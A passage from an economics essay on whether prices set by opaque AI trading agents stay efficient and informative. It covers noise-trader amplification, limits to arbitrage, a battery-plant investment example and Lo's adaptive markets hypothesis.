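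Suppose 5% of traders are informed, 1% are noise traders and 94% are outsiders. Assume that the informed traders' news, the remaining uncertainty about value and the noise traders' moods are all equally variable. By the paper's formulas, if noise traders overvalue the asset by $10, the price rises by about 99 cents, compared with about 10 cents if the outsiders ignored the price. But the outsiders also amplify the effect of real news. Good news worth $10 raises the price by $9.86, compared with 95 cents if they ignored it.

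Following the price therefore makes sense if outsiders know how rare noise traders are. If they overestimate how many AI agents are informed, they will amplify mistakes they should have bet against. Mendel and Shleifer think something similar may partly explain why insurance against defaults by financial firms was so cheap in the spring of 2007. On their account, sophisticated investors took the low price as evidence that the firms were safe.

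An arbitrageur who is sure that the agents are wrong may still hold back if she can't predict what they will do next. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) shows that unpredictable noise traders can push an asset's price far from its value, even when that value involves no risk, because arbitrageurs fear that the error will grow. A model update that changes how thousands of agents trade would create this kind of risk.

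The best reply is that arbitrageurs, like other readers of prices, can use a track record in place of reasons. Shleifer and Vishny give the example of buying shares that are cheap relative to the companies' assets, a strategy that historically beat the S&P 500 in about 60% of years. An arbitrageur could similarly measure how often prices recover after AI agents sell heavily. But frequent updates to the agents give arbitrageurs good reason to think the world is changing. Shleifer and Vishny note that arbitrageurs who believe this rely on shorter records, so they may give up after a few losses.

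### Informative prices direct capital well

Fama opened his 1970 paper with the claim that, ideally, prices give "accurate signals for resource allocation". This argument requires revelatory efficiency, meaning that people who invest in factories and research can learn something new and useful from prices. Prices that are hard to beat, or even correct, may not meet this requirement.

Suppose a battery maker is deciding whether to build a plant to supply a carmaker. The plant will earn $30 million if demand for electric cars is strong and lose $40 million if it isn't. The carmaker's shares rise by $10. The battery maker knows that two explanations are equally likely. Either traders have discovered that demand is strong, or demand is weak and traders have worked out that the carmaker will win a patent case. The shares are worth $10 more in both cases.

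Nobody can beat this price, and it forecasts the carmaker's value perfectly. But the battery maker would lose $5 million on average if it built the plant, so it doesn't build. If it knew the traders' reasons, it would build only when demand was strong and earn an average of $15 million. If the plant would instead earn $40 million or lose $30 million, it would build every time and earn an average of $5 million. Knowing the reasons would raise that to $20 million, so opacity costs it $15 million on average in both cases.

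Publishing how each AI trading agent works might not explain the prices the agents set. Frimpong and Mamuti argue that even well-documented models can produce prices that are hard to explain, because opacity also comes from how the models interact and adapt to one another.

The battery maker could also look at more prices. Strong demand for electric cars should raise the shares of other carmakers too, while a patent victory over one of them should not. A prediction market could offer a contract on next year's electric car sales, whose price would measure expected demand directly. Several prices can therefore partly substitute for a stated reason, at least when the possible causes affect assets differently. This wouldn't help with a cause that affects only one company, such as whether customers will like its next product.

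### Efficiency that varies with the traders

The economist Andrew Lo proposed an alternative in 2004, the adaptive markets hypothesis. In his view, people trade by rules of thumb learned from experience. These rules work well until conditions change, and then traders have to adapt or leave. A market's efficiency therefore varies with who is trading, how hard they compete and how well their habits suit current conditions. Lo illustrated this with monthly US share returns, which by one measure were harder to predict in parts of the 1950s than in the early 1990s.

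Something similar can happen in the selection models. Blume and Easley show that when several traders with different beliefs are equally fit to survive, none of them permanently dominates the market. Wealth keeps moving between them, and the price swings from reflecting one set of beliefs to reflecting another. The price may rarely be close to correct, even if one of the survivors has correct beliefs.

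Lo's view implies that prices become less efficient after many AI agents change models at once. Other traders then learn the agents' new habits, profit from their mistakes and gradually correct prices, until the next change. This correction should take longer when the agents are opaque, because other traders have to learn those habits from results alone. Where an asset's value takes years to become clear, frequent model updates could keep prices inefficient permanently.

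Simonian describes a much worse hypothetical future, in which AI systems trade entirely on predictions of one another and prices no longer reflect the economy. His "algorithmic market hypothesis", which shares its initials with Lo's, is that prices reflect "the dominant algorithmic interpretation of information".

As other traders adapt, they should limit how far agents can push prices away from value. If a share pays a reliable $10 a year and agents have pushed its price down to $50, a buyer earns 20% a year in dividends even if the agents never bid the price back up. The limit is much weaker for a young company that won't pay dividends for a decade, because a buyer has to wait or hope to resell to the agents.

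The adaptive view is hard to refute, since almost any level of efficiency fits it after the fact. Researchers can test it only if they say in advance when efficiency should fall. They could base such predictions on model updates if vendors publish the dates. For example, they could check whether prediction contract prices are less accurate in the two weeks after a major release than in the following two months, and whether the difference is larger where AI agents do more of the trading.
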